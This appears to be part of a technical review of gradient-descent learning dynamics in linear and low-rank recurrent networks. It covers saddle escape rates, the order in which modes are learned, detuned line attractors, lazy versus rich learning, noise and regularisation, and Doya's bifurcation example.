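$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,\big(g(b)-R(b)\,u\big),\qquad g(b)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_i\,b^{T-i},\qquad R(b)=\sum_{i=1}^{T}b^{2(T-i)}.$$

This is the S-shaped growth of the two-layer network, with $g(b)$ in place of the single strength $s$. $b$ has no comparable formula, because its equation contains powers of $b$ up to $2T-3$. Proca and colleagues approximated the path of $b$ by a series expansion over many short windows of training time.

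### The saddle and its escape rate

The published equations have a saddle at $a=c=0$. Every term in the equation for $a$ has a factor $c$, every term in the equation for $c$ has a factor $a$, and every term in the equation for $b$ has both. All three derivatives are therefore zero for any value of $b$, so the critical points form a line.

Close to this line, only the lowest powers of $a$ and $c$ matter:

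$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}\approx g(b)\,c,\qquad \tau\frac{dc}{dt}\approx g(b)\,a,\qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt}\approx g'(b)\,ac.$$

The speed of $b$ contains the product of two tiny numbers, so $b$ hardly moves at first. If $g$ is positive, the sum $a+c$ grows at the rate $g/\tau$ and the difference $a-c$ shrinks, as in the two-layer network. If $g$ is negative, the difference grows and the sum shrinks. The matrix of second derivatives of $E$ has eigenvalues $g$, $-g$ and 0, so every point on the line with nonzero $g$ is a strict saddle. This is consistent with the exact solution for $u$, whose early growth rate is $2g/\tau$, because $u$ is the product of two weights that each grow at $g/\tau$.

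For a sequence of ten inputs with $b=0.5$ and $\tau=1$, a mode that depends only on the last input ($s_{10}=1$) has $g=1$, while one that depends only on the first input ($s_1=1$) has $g=0.5^9=1/512$. Both modes have strength 1, but the weights of the second grow 512 times more slowly. The last-input mode would be equally slow if its strength were about 0.002.

Because the triples do not interact, a solution that has learned only some of the modes is also a saddle, and each missing mode grows at its own rate $g$. If the weights start at size $\varepsilon$, the wait before a mode is learned is roughly $\tau\ln(1/\varepsilon)/g$, which is logarithmic in the starting size, as in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. Learning a mode perfectly lowers the loss by $\tfrac12\sum_i s_i^2$. The loss of a linear recurrent network can therefore fall in steps, for the same reason as in a feedforward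 network, if the rates are far enough apart and the starting weights are small enough.

The escape rate describes only how fast the network leaves the saddle, and the loss may not drop right away. In the example with $s_1=1$, if $b$ stays at 0.5, $ac$ stops growing at $g/R$, or about 0.0015, because a larger value would let through too much of the nine later inputs, which are noise for this task. By then the loss has fallen by about one part in 350,000, and it can't fall much further until $b$ grows.

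At $b=0$, the escape rate is $s_T$, the correlation with the last input. If $s_T$ is also zero, all second derivatives vanish and the saddle is degenerate.

### Larger and later modes first

Proca and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks, like feedforward networks, learn modes with larger singular values sooner. They also conclude that recurrent networks learn a mode sooner when these values occur later in the sequence, as long as $b$ starts below 1. Later values help because of the factor $b^{T-i}$ in the formula for $g$, and how much they help depends on the initial value of $b$. The escape rates of three modes over ten inputs illustrate this. All three modes have $\sum_i s_i^2=1$, so each contributes 0.5 to the loss before training.

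| Inputs that matter | $g$ at $b=0.1$ | $g$ at $b=0.5$ | $g$ at $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten equally | 0.35 | 0.63 | 2.06 |
| First only | 0.000000001 | 0.002 | 0.39 |

With a weak recurrence, the mode that needs only the last input leaves the saddle first. At $b=0.9$, the mode that sums all ten inputs leaves first, because its contributions add up and few of them fade. The order of learning therefore depends on the strength of the recurrence as well as the task, whereas in the two-layer network with equal starting weights it depended only on the task.

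Proca and colleagues ran a simulation that separates the effect of lateness from that of size. They compared two tasks with seven inputs each, whose solutions have the same two values in opposite roles. In one task, the scale is 1.1 and the decay rate is 0.5, so the strengths rise to 1.1 at the last input. In the other, the scale is 0.5 and the decay rate is 1.1, so the strengths fall to 0.5. The network learned the task with rising strengths faster, even though those strengths add up to 2.2 over the sequence and the falling ones to 4.7. The escape rates at $b=0.5$ are consistent with this, at 1.47 for the rising strengths and 1.09 for the falling ones.

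"Later" here means closer to the output used in the training loss. Proca and colleagues also derived the equations for a network that produces an output at every step. If each target depends only on the input $k$ steps earlier, with strength $s$, the escape rate becomes $(T-k)\,b^k s$. The rate is higher for short lags because $b$ is raised to a smaller power and because more outputs provide examples of them.

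The task determines whether $b$ also stays near zero for a while. In the equation for $b$, the term for the next-to-last input has no factor of $b$, so a correlation with that input moves $b$ away from zero as soon as $a$ and $c$ have grown. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (2024) analyses the corresponding term for SSMs with a diagonal recurrence, where each diagonal entry changes at a rate given by a polynomial in that entry. If the polynomial's constant term is small, entries near zero barely change while larger ones grow faster, so the model learns a low-rank recurrent matrix greedily. If the last elements of some training sequence are relatively large, the constant term is not small, and greedy learning generally doesn't happen. An SSM can therefore fail to learn its decay rates in steps even when they start near zero.

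### What the experiments measured

Proca and colleagues first trained the parts of a mode separately. With the recurrence frozen, the product $ac$ reached scales of 2, 1 and 0.5 along S-shaped curves that matched the exact solution. With $ac$ frozen, $b$ learned how the strengths changed over the sequence, and the short-window approximation tracked the changes in $b$ during training. These runs support the view that $ac$ learns the scale and $b$ learns the change over the sequence, but they don't test the equations in the hardest case, when $b$ and $ac$ change together.

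A second experiment dropped the assumptions of white inputs and aligned weights. Networks that started with small random weights received four noisy input signals from a simulated sensory task and learned to output either the sum or the mean of each signal over four steps. The theory predicts recurrent singular values of 1 for both tasks, and a product of input and output weights of 1 for the sum and $1/4$ for the mean. The trained networks converged to these values. Proca and colleagues then tested them on sequences of 50, 75 and 100 steps. The networks trained on sums remained accurate. The error of those trained on means grew with length, as expected, because a network that always multiplies the sum by $1/4$ gives an answer 12.5 times too large at 50 steps.

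The third experiment tested whether recurrence favours rich learning over lazy learning. It used the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. The kernel stays constant in lazy learning. Proca and colleagues measured its change as one minus the cosine similarity between its values before and after training, for sequences of one to eight steps and starting scales from 0.01 to 0.5. The kernel changed more with more than one step than with one step, the feedforward case, and did so over a wider range of starting scales. The starting size of the recurrent weights mattered more than that of the input and output weights. Widening the hidden layer from 4 units to 300 confined most of the change to smaller starting weights. Proca and colleagues caution that longer sequences amplify any change in the weights, so a larger kernel change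 at eight steps than at four doesn't prove richer learning.

None of these experiments shows several successive loss drops. The run with three scales comes closest. With equal starting weights, the escape rates are in the ratio 4:2:1, so if one network learned all three modes from small enough weights, its loss would fall in three steps. But Proca and colleagues plotted the strengths of the modes, not the loss. In the integration task, all four signals have the same target scale and the same recurrence, so the theory gives no reason for them to be learned at separate times. The kernel study compares only the beginning and end of training, and a network's features can change a great deal during a single smooth drop in the loss. The prediction of a staircase in the loss comes from the equations, and each experiment supports only part of them.

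### Phase transitions across tasks

Proca and colleagues also report a "phase transition" for tasks that one triple cannot fit. The term is easy to misread as a sudden drop in loss during training, which is not what it means here. Suppose the strengths follow a geometric sequence up to the next-to-last input, but the last has an unrelated value $\kappa$. The triple can either have $b$ near 0 and $ac$ near $\kappa$, treating the task as feedforward and ignoring earlier inputs, or follow the geometric sequence and get the last input wrong.

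Expanding the square in the energy function, with $g$ and $R$ as defined above, shows what decides between them:

$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{T}s_i^2-ac\,g(b)+\frac12\,(ac)^2R(b).$$

The last term is the average squared output, and it grows with the size of $b$. Memory therefore increases this term, even though training includes no explicit penalty on the weights. If using past inputs doesn't lower the rest of the loss enough to offset that increase, the best solution has no recurrence.

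The simplest example has only two nonzero strengths, $s_1$ and $s_T$, and the best solution depends on their ratio $s_1/s_T$. For three inputs, Proca and colleagues showed that the best $b$ moves continuously away from zero once the ratio passes $1/2$, which is a second-order transition. For more than three inputs, the best $b$ jumps from zero to a distant value, which is a first-order transition. The jump occurs at a ratio of 1 in their approximation, and near 1.17 in numerical minimisation for longer sequences.

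This transition is plotted against a property of the task. Each point on the curve is the solution to a different training problem, and the loss curves for two neighbouring points can both be completely smooth. A loss drop during training happens within one problem, as the weights change and the task stays fixed. A jump in the best solution also doesn't guarantee a jump in the solution that training finds. *How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson, 2026) points out that gradient flow from $b=0$ cannot detect a first-order transition, because it stays near the old solution while the better one is far away.

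*Learning Dynamics of Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Proca, Shanahan and Mediano, 2024), an earlier conference abstract, describes a "bifurcation" around $b=0$, where training pushes $b$ towards either positive or negative values and so towards the best solution or a worse one. "Bifurcation" here means that the paths of the weights through parameter space diverge, not that the hidden state gains or loses an attractor.

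### Two decay rates through one channel

Perpendicular input patterns and perpendicular output patterns keep two modes from interfering, even if their decay rates are identical. A harder case is a network with one input and one output whose target contains two decay rates, such as the filter $e^{-k}+e^{-0.1k}$ in continuous sequence time, where $k$ is the time since an input arrived.

Each correlation matrix is now a single number, so the singular value decomposition finds only one mode. Its strengths are a sum of two exponentials and not a geometric sequence, which means that one triple can't fit it. The network needs two units, and these interfere. For white inputs, the overlap between two exponential filters with rates $p$ and $q$, scaled so that identical filters have an overlap of 1, is

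$$\frac{2\sqrt{pq}}{p+q}.$$

For rates of 1 and 0.1, the overlap is about 0.57. It falls to 0.1 only when one rate is roughly 400 times the other. In discrete time, eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.99 have a similar overlap of 0.56. The squared error contains a product of the two units' outputs, so the gradient for each unit depends on what the other has already learned.

The interference changes the partly learned solution. If the network could use only one exponential, the best choice would be about $1.40\,e^{-0.14k}$, which has neither of the target's rates. It would remove 97% of the initial loss, leaving at most 3% for a second drop. The interference would also delay that drop. If the fast component had its own input and output, a second unit with tiny input and output weights and a decay rate of 1 would grow at a rate of 0.5. Next to the best single exponential, it would grow at only 0.18,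 because the first unit already covers much of the fast component. With a decay rate of 0.14, the second unit would not grow to first order, because no error remains along that filter.

These numbers describe one possible stopping point, and training may not pass near it. Bordelon and colleagues simulated a linear network learning three decay rates through one input and one output. Two eigenvalues left the others as a complex pair, then met on the real axis and separated. They later collided again and became complex before all three reached their real targets. Bordelon and colleagues say their current analytical tools can't handle these collisions. Collisions also occurred when the target was a single damped oscillation and the starting weights were very small. One eigenvalue emerged along the negative real axis, a second followed, and the two met and left the axis as a complex pair. Neither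 path resembles a sequence of independent components, each growing to its final value.

Modes still interfere with each other near the solution. For a network that already fits its target, Zucchet and Orvieto computed the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the recurrent eigenvalues, which include a term that couples pairs of eigenvalues. With uncorrelated inputs, this term is largest for complex-conjugate pairs. As the inputs become more correlated, it grows for pairs in which one eigenvalue is close to 1.

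### What survives without the assumptions

Proca and colleagues derived a second version of the theory to include rotations. It assumes that the correlation matrices have the same eigenvectors at every position, in place of the same singular vectors, and lets $a$, $b$ and $c$ be complex numbers. With $d_i$ as the eigenvalue at position $i$, each mode's energy becomes

$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left|d_i-c\,b^{T-i}a\right|^2.$$

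The equations again separate. A complex $b$ has a size, which sets how fast the mode fades, and an angle, which sets how far it turns at each step. In simulations by Proca and colleagues, the angle began to adapt immediately while the size took longer, much as weights align before they grow in feedforward networks. Modes with larger sizes still learned faster. When the starting weights were large, the angle also affected learning speed, because some targets lay farther than others from the starting value of $b$. This effect was slight when the starting weights were small.

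The eigenvector version requires as many outputs as inputs, and it still gives each direction only one recurrent weight. So it can describe two signals rotating into each other, but not a damped oscillation through one input and one output, which needs two eigenvalues for a single direction. It also doesn't solve the problem of two decay rates.

Fokam and colleagues dropped the assumption that inputs are uncorrelated over time. They kept the other two assumptions and let inputs at different steps correlate in the same way in every direction. The modes still decouple, and $a^2-c^2$ stays constant during training, as in the two-layer network. The saddle calculation is also unchanged, because correlation between inputs affects only the average squared output. That term contains $a^2c^2$, so it does not influence the first escape from $a=c=0$.

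Correlation between inputs changes the recurrent weight a network learns. For a task with strengths $0.6^{T-i}$, Fokam and colleagues trained single triples on inputs whose correlation between neighbouring steps was $\rho$. The recurrent weight settled at 0.60 for uncorrelated inputs, at 0.41 for $\rho=0.3$, at 0 for $\rho=0.6$ and at −0.50 for $\rho=0.9$. At $\rho=0.6$ it first rose and then returned to zero, so a network can build memory during training and later remove it. When inputs are correlated, the present input already carries information about the previous one, so memory helps only if the target depends on the previous input more than this overlap accounts for.

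With correlated inputs, a single triple generally can't fit this task. The ideal filter is a geometric tail at rate 0.6 plus an extra weight on the last input, which is equivalent to a second unit with rate 0. Fokam and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units, starting from small random weights with no alignment. In all 100 runs, across five values of $\rho$ from 0.7 to 0.9, the two recurrent eigenvalues settled at 0.6 and 0. Gradient descent found both components even though the outputs of two such units have a correlation of about 0.95 at $\rho=0.9$, but this overlap means the theory can't treat each decay rate as a mode with its own saddle and its own predictable drop in loss.

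## How gradient descent builds a slow memory from small weights

The equations of Proca and colleagues have no exact solution when a mode's recurrent weight changes together with its input and output weights. Bordelon and colleagues solved a version of this case almost completely. Their network runs in continuous time and learns a leaky integrator, a running total that fades exponentially. Training from small weights again begins near a saddle, but the steepness of the drop in loss that follows has a separate cause.

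The network's state follows

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+Wh+u\,x(t),\qquad y=v^{\top}h,$$

where $x$ is white noise, $u$ is the read-in vector and $v$ the readout vector. Here $t$ is sequence time again, and $s$ is training time. Without $W$, the state would decay at rate 1. Training compares the network's filter, $f(t)=v^{\top}e^{-(I-W)t}u$, with the target $e^{-c_*t}$. A small $c_*$ means a long memory: at $c_*=0.2$ the target fades over about 5 units of sequence time, and at $c_*=0.01$ over about 100. The loss is half the squared difference between the two filters,

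$$E=\frac12\int_0^\infty\left(f(t)-e^{-c_*t}\right)^2dt.$$

All weights start at random values with scale $\sigma$. The vectors $u$ and $v$ have length about $\sigma$, and in a large network the eigenvalues of $W$ fill a disc of radius $\sigma$ around zero, called the bulk. Time runs twice as fast in Bordelon and colleagues' equations for late training as in their equations for early training. All equations below use the early-training time scale, which corresponds to gradient flow on $E$.

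### Alignment and escape

While the weights are tiny, the network's filter is almost zero and the error is the whole target. To leading order, gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{du}{ds}\approx\frac{v}{1+c_*},\qquad \frac{dv}{ds}\approx\frac{u}{1+c_*},\qquad \frac{dW}{ds}\approx\frac{v\,u^{\top}}{(1+c_*)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1+c_*)$ is the overlap between the target and $e^{-t}$, the filter of a network without recurrence. As in a two-layer network, the sum $u+v$ grows exponentially and the difference $u-v$ shrinks, so both vectors turn toward the average of their starting directions. The direction in which the network stores its memory therefore depends on the random initialization, not the task.

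The recurrent matrix changes by multiples of $v\,u^{\top}$, a matrix of rank one. Once $u$ and $v$ point the same way, this addition has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which grows twice as fast as $u$ and $v$ do. It leaves the bulk when it exceeds $\sigma$, at about

$$s_{\text{escape}}\approx\frac{1+c_*}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{4(1+c_*)}{\sigma}\right).$$

For $c_*=0.2$, making the starting weights a hundred times smaller, from $\sigma=0.2$ to $\sigma=0.002$, increases the escape time only from 1.9 to 4.7 units of training time.

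If $\sigma$ is small, the loss has barely changed at this point. With $\sigma=0.002$, the filter's strength at escape is about 0.005, and it takes roughly another 3 units to grow to order 1. The eigenvalue therefore leaves the bulk a little past the middle of the plateau.

### Two equations for the rest of training

After alignment, gradient flow changes the weights only along the shared direction. Three numbers then describe the network: the lengths of $u$ and $v$, and the outlying eigenvalue of $W$, which Bordelon and colleagues write as $1-c$. Small starting weights keep the two lengths nearly equal, as in a two-layer network. With $u$ now standing for this common length, the filter is $u^2e^{-ct}$, and training follows

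$$\frac{du}{ds}=u\left(\frac{1}{c+c_*}-\frac{u^2}{2c}\right),\qquad \frac{dc}{ds}=u^2\left(\frac{u^2}{4c^2}-\frac{1}{(c+c_*)^2}\right).$$

These equations are gradient flow on an effective loss,

$$E(u,c)=\frac{u^4}{4c}-\frac{u^2}{c+c_*}+\frac{1}{4c_*},$$

provided that $u$ moves at half the rate of $c$, because it stands for two sets of weights. The first term measures the size of the network's own output. It grows as $c$ falls, because a slower decay lets more past input accumulate. The second term rewards overlap with the target, and the third is the loss of a network with no output.

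The flow ends at $u=1$ and $c=c_*$, where the network matches the target exactly. Bordelon and colleagues call the trained network a "detuned line attractor", although its state still decays to zero without input, as it did before training. Whether this counts as a new attractor matters for the bifurcation account.

They checked the equations against networks with 250 neurons and 63,000 trainable weights. With $c_*=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.2$, the outlying eigenvalue closely followed the predicted path. Their simulations computed the loss directly from the filter, so the gradients had no sampling noise. The match supports the reduction to two numbers, but the simulations don't test how well the theory describes training on finite batches of noisy sequences.

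### Two causes of a sudden drop

The wait near the saddle grows with $\ln(1/\sigma)$ and hardly depends on how long the memory has to be, because the early growth rate only changes from 0.83 for $c_*=0.2$ to 0.99 for $c_*=0.01$. The drop that follows is steep because the reduced equations contain powers of $1/c$. A network with a long memory is very sensitive to its decay rate, so the gradient is large when $c$ is small and reduces $c$ even faster.

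A long memory shows how strong this effect is. For $c_*=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.002$, the reduced equations take about 6.4 units of training time to bring $c$ from 1 to 0.5. The remaining stages are far shorter:

| Decay rate $c$ | Share of initial loss remaining | Training time until $c$ reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 0.0007 |
| 0.02 | 21% | 0.00002 |

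For the shorter memory, $c_*=0.2$, only about a third of the loss remains when $c$ reaches 0.5, so most of the improvement comes while the filter is still gaining strength, and the loss drops more gently.

Bordelon and colleagues isolated the second cause by fixing $u=1$ and training only $c$. In the limit of a very long memory, where $c_*$ goes to zero, the equation for $c$ becomes $dc/ds=-3/(4c^2)$, with the solution

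$$c(s)^3=c(0)^3-\frac94\,s.$$

The cube of $c$ falls linearly and reaches zero at $s=4c(0)^3/9$, or $2c(0)^3/9$ on the faster clock of the published equation. As a result, $c$ itself falls slowly at first and then rapidly. It takes 87.5% of the time to fall from $c(0)$ to $c(0)/2$, and only the last 0.1% to fall from $c(0)/10$ to zero.

This version has no saddle at the start. With $c(0)=1$, the gradient for $c$ is 0.75 from the first step, yet the loss curve would still look like a plateau followed by a drop. For $c_*=0.01$, the loss is about 24.3 at $c=1$ and still 23.5 at $c=0.5$. A flat stretch in the loss curve of a linear recurrent network therefore doesn't establish that training is near a saddle. Starting from smaller weights can distinguish the two causes, because it lengthens a wait at a saddle but not the slow start of $c$ when $u$ is already large.

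The steep region also limits the size of a training step. Near the solution, the second derivative of $E$ with respect to $c$ is $1/(4c_*^3)$, so gradient descent is stable only if each step advances $s$ by less than $8c_*^3$. This limit is 0.064 for $c_*=0.2$ and 0.000008 for $c_*=0.01$. A step size that works throughout the plateau can move $c$ far past its target during the drop and cause a loss spike.

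Even under gradient flow, $c$ can overshoot. Bordelon and colleagues sometimes saw this in simulations, and at $c=c_*$ their reduced equation becomes

$$\frac{dc}{ds}=\frac{u^2(u^2-1)}{4c_*^2}.$$

They attribute the overshoot to $u$ growing past 1, but the sign of this expression implies otherwise when $c$ comes down from above. If $u$ exceeds 1, the expression is positive and $c$ can't cross the target. $c$ falls below the target only if $u$ is still less than 1, and it returns as $u$ rises toward 1. For very long memories learned from tiny weights, the reduced equations give $u^2\approx0.87$ when $c$ reaches the target, so the network's memory would briefly be too long.

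### The same function with and without a plateau

Bordelon and colleagues need small starting weights to derive their two equations. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, removed this requirement for linear networks whose recurrent matrix has rank one throughout training. Such a network consists of four vectors: one for the input, two that form the recurrent matrix, and one for the readout. Four of the six inner products between these vectors determine the network's output for any input. The other two inner products and the four lengths don't affect the output, but they affect how fast gradient descent changes the output. All ten numbers obey a closed set of equations that is exact under gradient flow.

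Ger and Barak then built two networks that agreed in the first four numbers and differed in some of the other six. Their hidden activity and outputs were identical, and adding noise to the input revealed no difference. When both were trained on the exponential filter, one went through a marked plateau and the other did not. The ten equations predicted both loss curves.

The two networks had the same decay rates before training, and so the same attractors. The sizes and angles of their weight vectors predicted which network would plateau, which the initial attractors could not have done. This is strong evidence that weight geometry alone can determine whether a plateau occurs, although it comes from one pair of constructed networks.

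### Oscillations and several timescales

A damped oscillation, $e^{-c_*t}\cos(\omega_*t)$, requires a pair of complex eigenvalues, $1-c_*\pm i\omega_*$. Bordelon and colleagues trained networks of 250 neurons on this filter with $c_*=0.1$ and $\omega_*=1$. When the starting weights were very small, the first eigenvalue took the detour along the negative real axis described earlier, although both target eigenvalues have a real part of 0.9.

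The best fit possible with a single real eigenvalue helps to explain this detour. The target changes sign after about 1.6 units of sequence time, so the best-fitting single exponential decays quickly, at a rate of about 1.7, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of $-0.7$. This filter would remove only about a quarter of the loss, and the network needs a second eigenvalue to produce the oscillation.

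The theory for this task covers only the dynamics after both eigenvalues have escaped. Bordelon and colleagues placed two eigenvalues outside the bulk by hand, aligned the read-in and readout with the matching directions, and reduced the network to two neurons with eight weights. This model reproduced the complicated paths of the eigenvalues in the full network. It deviated more from the full network when $\sigma$ was larger, because the eigenvalues then interacted with the bulk. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) replicated the complex pair's emergence and found faster convergence when the initial recurrent weights were larger.

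Bordelon and colleagues simulated targets with several decay rates, where the eigenvalues collide, but have no theory for them. They did not derive an order of learning, a separate escape time for each timescale, or a loss curve with several steps. Their solved case therefore explains a single plateau and drop. Explaining several drops, in which the network learns one memory after another, would require a theory of how the eigenvalues interact.

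### Large starting weights

A network with large random weights already contains many timescales. In the lazy regime, it learns by mixing them, and its eigenvalues hardly move. Bordelon and colleagues trained a network with $\sigma=0.98$ on a target eigenvalue of 0.7, and its spectrum did not visibly change.

They proved when this is possible in the limit of infinitely many neurons. A network can lazily learn the filter $e^{-c_*t}$ exactly if

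$$1-\sigma<c_*<1+\sigma,$$

that is, if the target eigenvalue $1-c_*$ lies inside the initial bulk. Outside this range, the required weight change would grow without limit in the lazy approximation, so the network has to change its recurrence substantially. In networks of 250 neurons, the weight change increased as $1-c_*$ passed $\sigma$, but gradually. The finite number of neurons blurs the threshold, and so does stopping training after a finite time.

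The same rule holds for oscillations if $\sqrt{(1-c_*)^2+\omega_*^2}$ is less than $\sigma$. For the oscillator with $c_*=0.1$ and $\omega_*=1$, this quantity is about 1.35. Since the initial network is stable only for $\sigma$ below 1, a network with a stable random initialization cannot learn that filter lazily. Longer memories also require a large $\sigma$. For a target with $c_*=0.01$, $\sigma$ must be above 0.99, which is so close to the stability boundary that a random network of modest size may already be unstable.

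### Noise and regularisation

In all these results, the only randomness during a run is in the input. Vastola and Rajan added noise to the hidden state itself and a penalty on large read-in and readout weights, $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(\lVert u\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2)$. The noise can be stronger in some directions of the state than in others. For a direction with noise level $\eta$, and with the same natural decay rate of 1 as above, the read-in and readout weights grow from small values at the rate

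$$\lambda=-\kappa-\frac{\eta}{4}+\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{16}+\frac{1}{(1+c_*)^2}}.$$

For $c_*=0.2$ and no penalty, the rate is 0.83 without noise, 0.62 at $\eta=1$ and 0.30 at $\eta=4$. These differences compound exponentially, so the weights end up along the least noisy direction of the state. Uneven noise in the network therefore makes the solutions from different random starts much more similar than they are without noise, when the random start determines the direction.

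Noise also upsets the balance between the two vectors. Only the readout picks up noise from the state, so a network can reduce the noise in its output by amplifying the input and shrinking the readout. Vastola and Rajan found that, without a penalty, the read-in grows indefinitely while the readout shrinks to zero, and their product approaches the right value.

Noise alone never prevents the escape, because the square root always exceeds $\eta/4$. But a penalty can make $\lambda$ negative in every direction, so that the weights shrink back toward zero and the saddle at the origin becomes a stable solution. This happens when $\kappa$ exceeds the value of $\lambda$ at $\kappa=0$ for the direction with the least noise. At $c_*=0.2$, a penalty of $\kappa=0.5$ still permits escape if that direction has a noise level of 1, but not if it has a noise level of 4. In the second case, the loss would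 stay flat no matter how long training continued.

Vastola and Rajan also calculated that, for $c_*=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.2$, the zero solution becomes the best one available at a noise level of about 12.4. Based on the growth rate, however, training from near-zero weights already fails at about 6.5. Between these levels, a network with a working memory would have a lower total loss, but training from small weights can't reach it. This is because the read-in and readout are more useful with a slow recurrence, which the network lacks at the start.

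A different failure occurs if the read-in and readout are fixed at 1 and only the decay rate $c$ is trainable. A slow memory accumulates noise, so training shortens the memory to limit the noise. At a noise level of 1, the best decay rate is about 2.4 times the target. At 3 or above, no finite decay rate is best, and training drives $c$ toward infinity.

### A memory scored at a single moment

The integrator's loss compares the filters at all times, so its term $u^4/(4c)$ becomes infinite at the stability boundary, $c=0$. This keeps gradient flow away from the boundary. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a task without this barrier. A linear network receives a single pulse and has to reproduce its size after a delay $\tau$. The loss depends only on the output at that moment.

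From small weights, the read-in, the readout and a rank-one recurrent matrix again align along one direction. The early growth rate is now $e^{-\tau}$, because a network without recurrence retains only this fraction of the pulse. The rate is 0.37 for a delay of 1 and about 0.00005 for a delay of 10. The time training spends near the saddle therefore grows exponentially with the delay, whereas for the integrator it hardly depends on the length of the memory. So whether a long memory takes a long time to emerge depends partly on how the task is scored.

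Let $b$ be the common length of the read-in and readout, $w$ the outlying eigenvalue, and $\tau$ the delay. Qian and Pehlevan showed that if the starting weights are balanced and very small, $w=\tfrac{\tau}{2}b^2$ throughout training. Learning ends when $b^2e^{(w-1)\tau}=1$. For a delay of 2, the final $w$ is 1, which is the stability boundary in this notation, and any longer delay makes the final $w$ larger than 1. For $\tau=4$, it is about 1.14. The network then gives the correct output at the scored moment, but its state grows without limit afterward.

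Gradient flow can therefore carry a linear network across the stability boundary while the loss falls smoothly toward zero. Qian and Pehlevan capped the eigenvalue at 1 to obtain stable solutions. The read-in and readout weights then completed the learning, which followed the S-shaped curve of a two-layer network.

### Low-rank changes as a general pattern

Earlier work had found that recurrent networks learn through low-rank changes. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, trained tanh networks of 256 neurons on three tasks from neuroscience: remembering the signs of the latest pulses in two channels, judging whichever of two noisy signals a cue pointed to, and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. They replaced the trained change in the recurrent matrix with its best low-rank approximation. When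 the initial recurrent weights were zero, ranks of 2, 4 and 6 were enough for the three tasks.

The pattern also held in an LSTM, a gated recurrent network, that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The network kept its final accuracy with only the random initial weights plus a rank-10 approximation of the changes training made to them. Truncating the complete weight matrices instead required more than half of the full rank of 256 to keep that accuracy.

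The tasks don't require this low rank. Bordelon and colleagues constructed a chain of 50 neurons, each passing its activity to the next, that approximates the integrator with $c_*=0.2$ to a loss below $10^{-16}$. Its recurrent matrix has rank 49. Gradient descent from small weights doesn't find such solutions because the rank-one change grows first and removes the error that would drive other changes.

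Low-rank growth can occur without a saddle, so it is not evidence of one. Schuessler and colleagues analysed a linear network trained to turn a constant input into a constant output $\hat z$. Its read-in $m$ and readout $r$ were fixed, random and of ordinary size, and training changed only the recurrent matrix $W$. Starting from $W=0$, the first change in $W$ is $\hat z\,r\,m^{\top}$ times the training time, which has rank one. A second singular value appears only in proportion to the cube of the training time. Yet the gradient is not small at the start, and the loss begins to fall at once. The change has low rank because the input and output each supply only one direction.

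When Schuessler and colleagues gave a linear network the same vector for read-in and readout and no initial recurrence, it failed to learn an oscillation, which needs at least two directions. The network learned the task when random initial recurrent weights supplied the missing direction. The need for a second direction may also explain why the oscillator's escape path depends so strongly on $\sigma$. Alignment leaves $u$ and $v$ with one shared direction, so the second must come from the remaining random weights.

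For the constant-output task, the output contains the inverse of $I-W$ and diverges as an eigenvalue of $W$ approaches 1. Under gradient flow, the output reaches its target before the eigenvalue reaches 1, and learning stops. With finite steps, a large target and strong initial recurrence, Schuessler and colleagues saw the largest eigenvalue cross 1, the gradient explode and training fail. In this case, the loss spikes when the eigenvalue crosses the stability boundary, but it crosses because the gradient step was too large.

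Schuessler and colleagues' three nonlinear tasks also produced plateaus, which became shorter and smoother with stronger initial recurrence. They suggested that these plateaus could be related to qualitative changes in the network's dynamics, such as the appearance of new fixed points. They did not attribute them to the order in which the network learns the modes of the data.

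## The bifurcation account of loss jumps

The suggestion by Schuessler and colleagues resembles Doya's observation, from the early 1990s, that the loss can jump when a network crosses a bifurcation. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) analysed Doya's example, a single unit with a recurrent weight of 5 and a trainable bias (a constant added at every step).

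### One unit with two resting states

Let the unit follow $x_t=5\,\sigma(x_{t-1})+b$ and output $\sigma(x_t)$, where $b$ is the bias and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. If $b$ lies between about −2.656 and −2.344, the unit has two attractors with an unstable fixed point between them. Outside this range, it has one attractor.

Suppose the state sits at the upper attractor while the bias $b$ slowly decreases. The output falls gradually to 0.72. At $b=-2.656$ the upper attractor merges with the unstable fixed point in a saddle-node bifurcation and disappears, and the output drops to 0.11. Raising $b$ slightly doesn't restore the earlier output. As $b$ increases, the output climbs to 0.28, then jumps to 0.89 when $b$ reaches −2.344. No value of $b$ gives a stable output between 0.28 and 0.72, so a network can't learn to hold an output of 0.5 by adjusting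 $b$.

Pascanu and colleagues added a second way for the output to switch. A state that starts at $x=0.5$ ends at the upper attractor when $b$ is just above −2.612 and at the lower one when $b$ is just below, so the final output changes from 0.80 to 0.12. Both attractors exist on either side of this value, but the starting state lies in a different basin of attraction on each side. A bifurcation can also affect an attractor that the network never visits. Pascanu and colleagues therefore concluded that crossing a bifurcation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for gradients to explode.

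Both switches are discontinuous only for infinitely long sequences. After any finite number of steps, the output is a smooth function of $b$, though it can be very steep. The same is true of a linear unit without input. At a recurrent weight of 1.1, the derivative of its state after 50 steps with respect to that weight is about 5,300 times the starting state.

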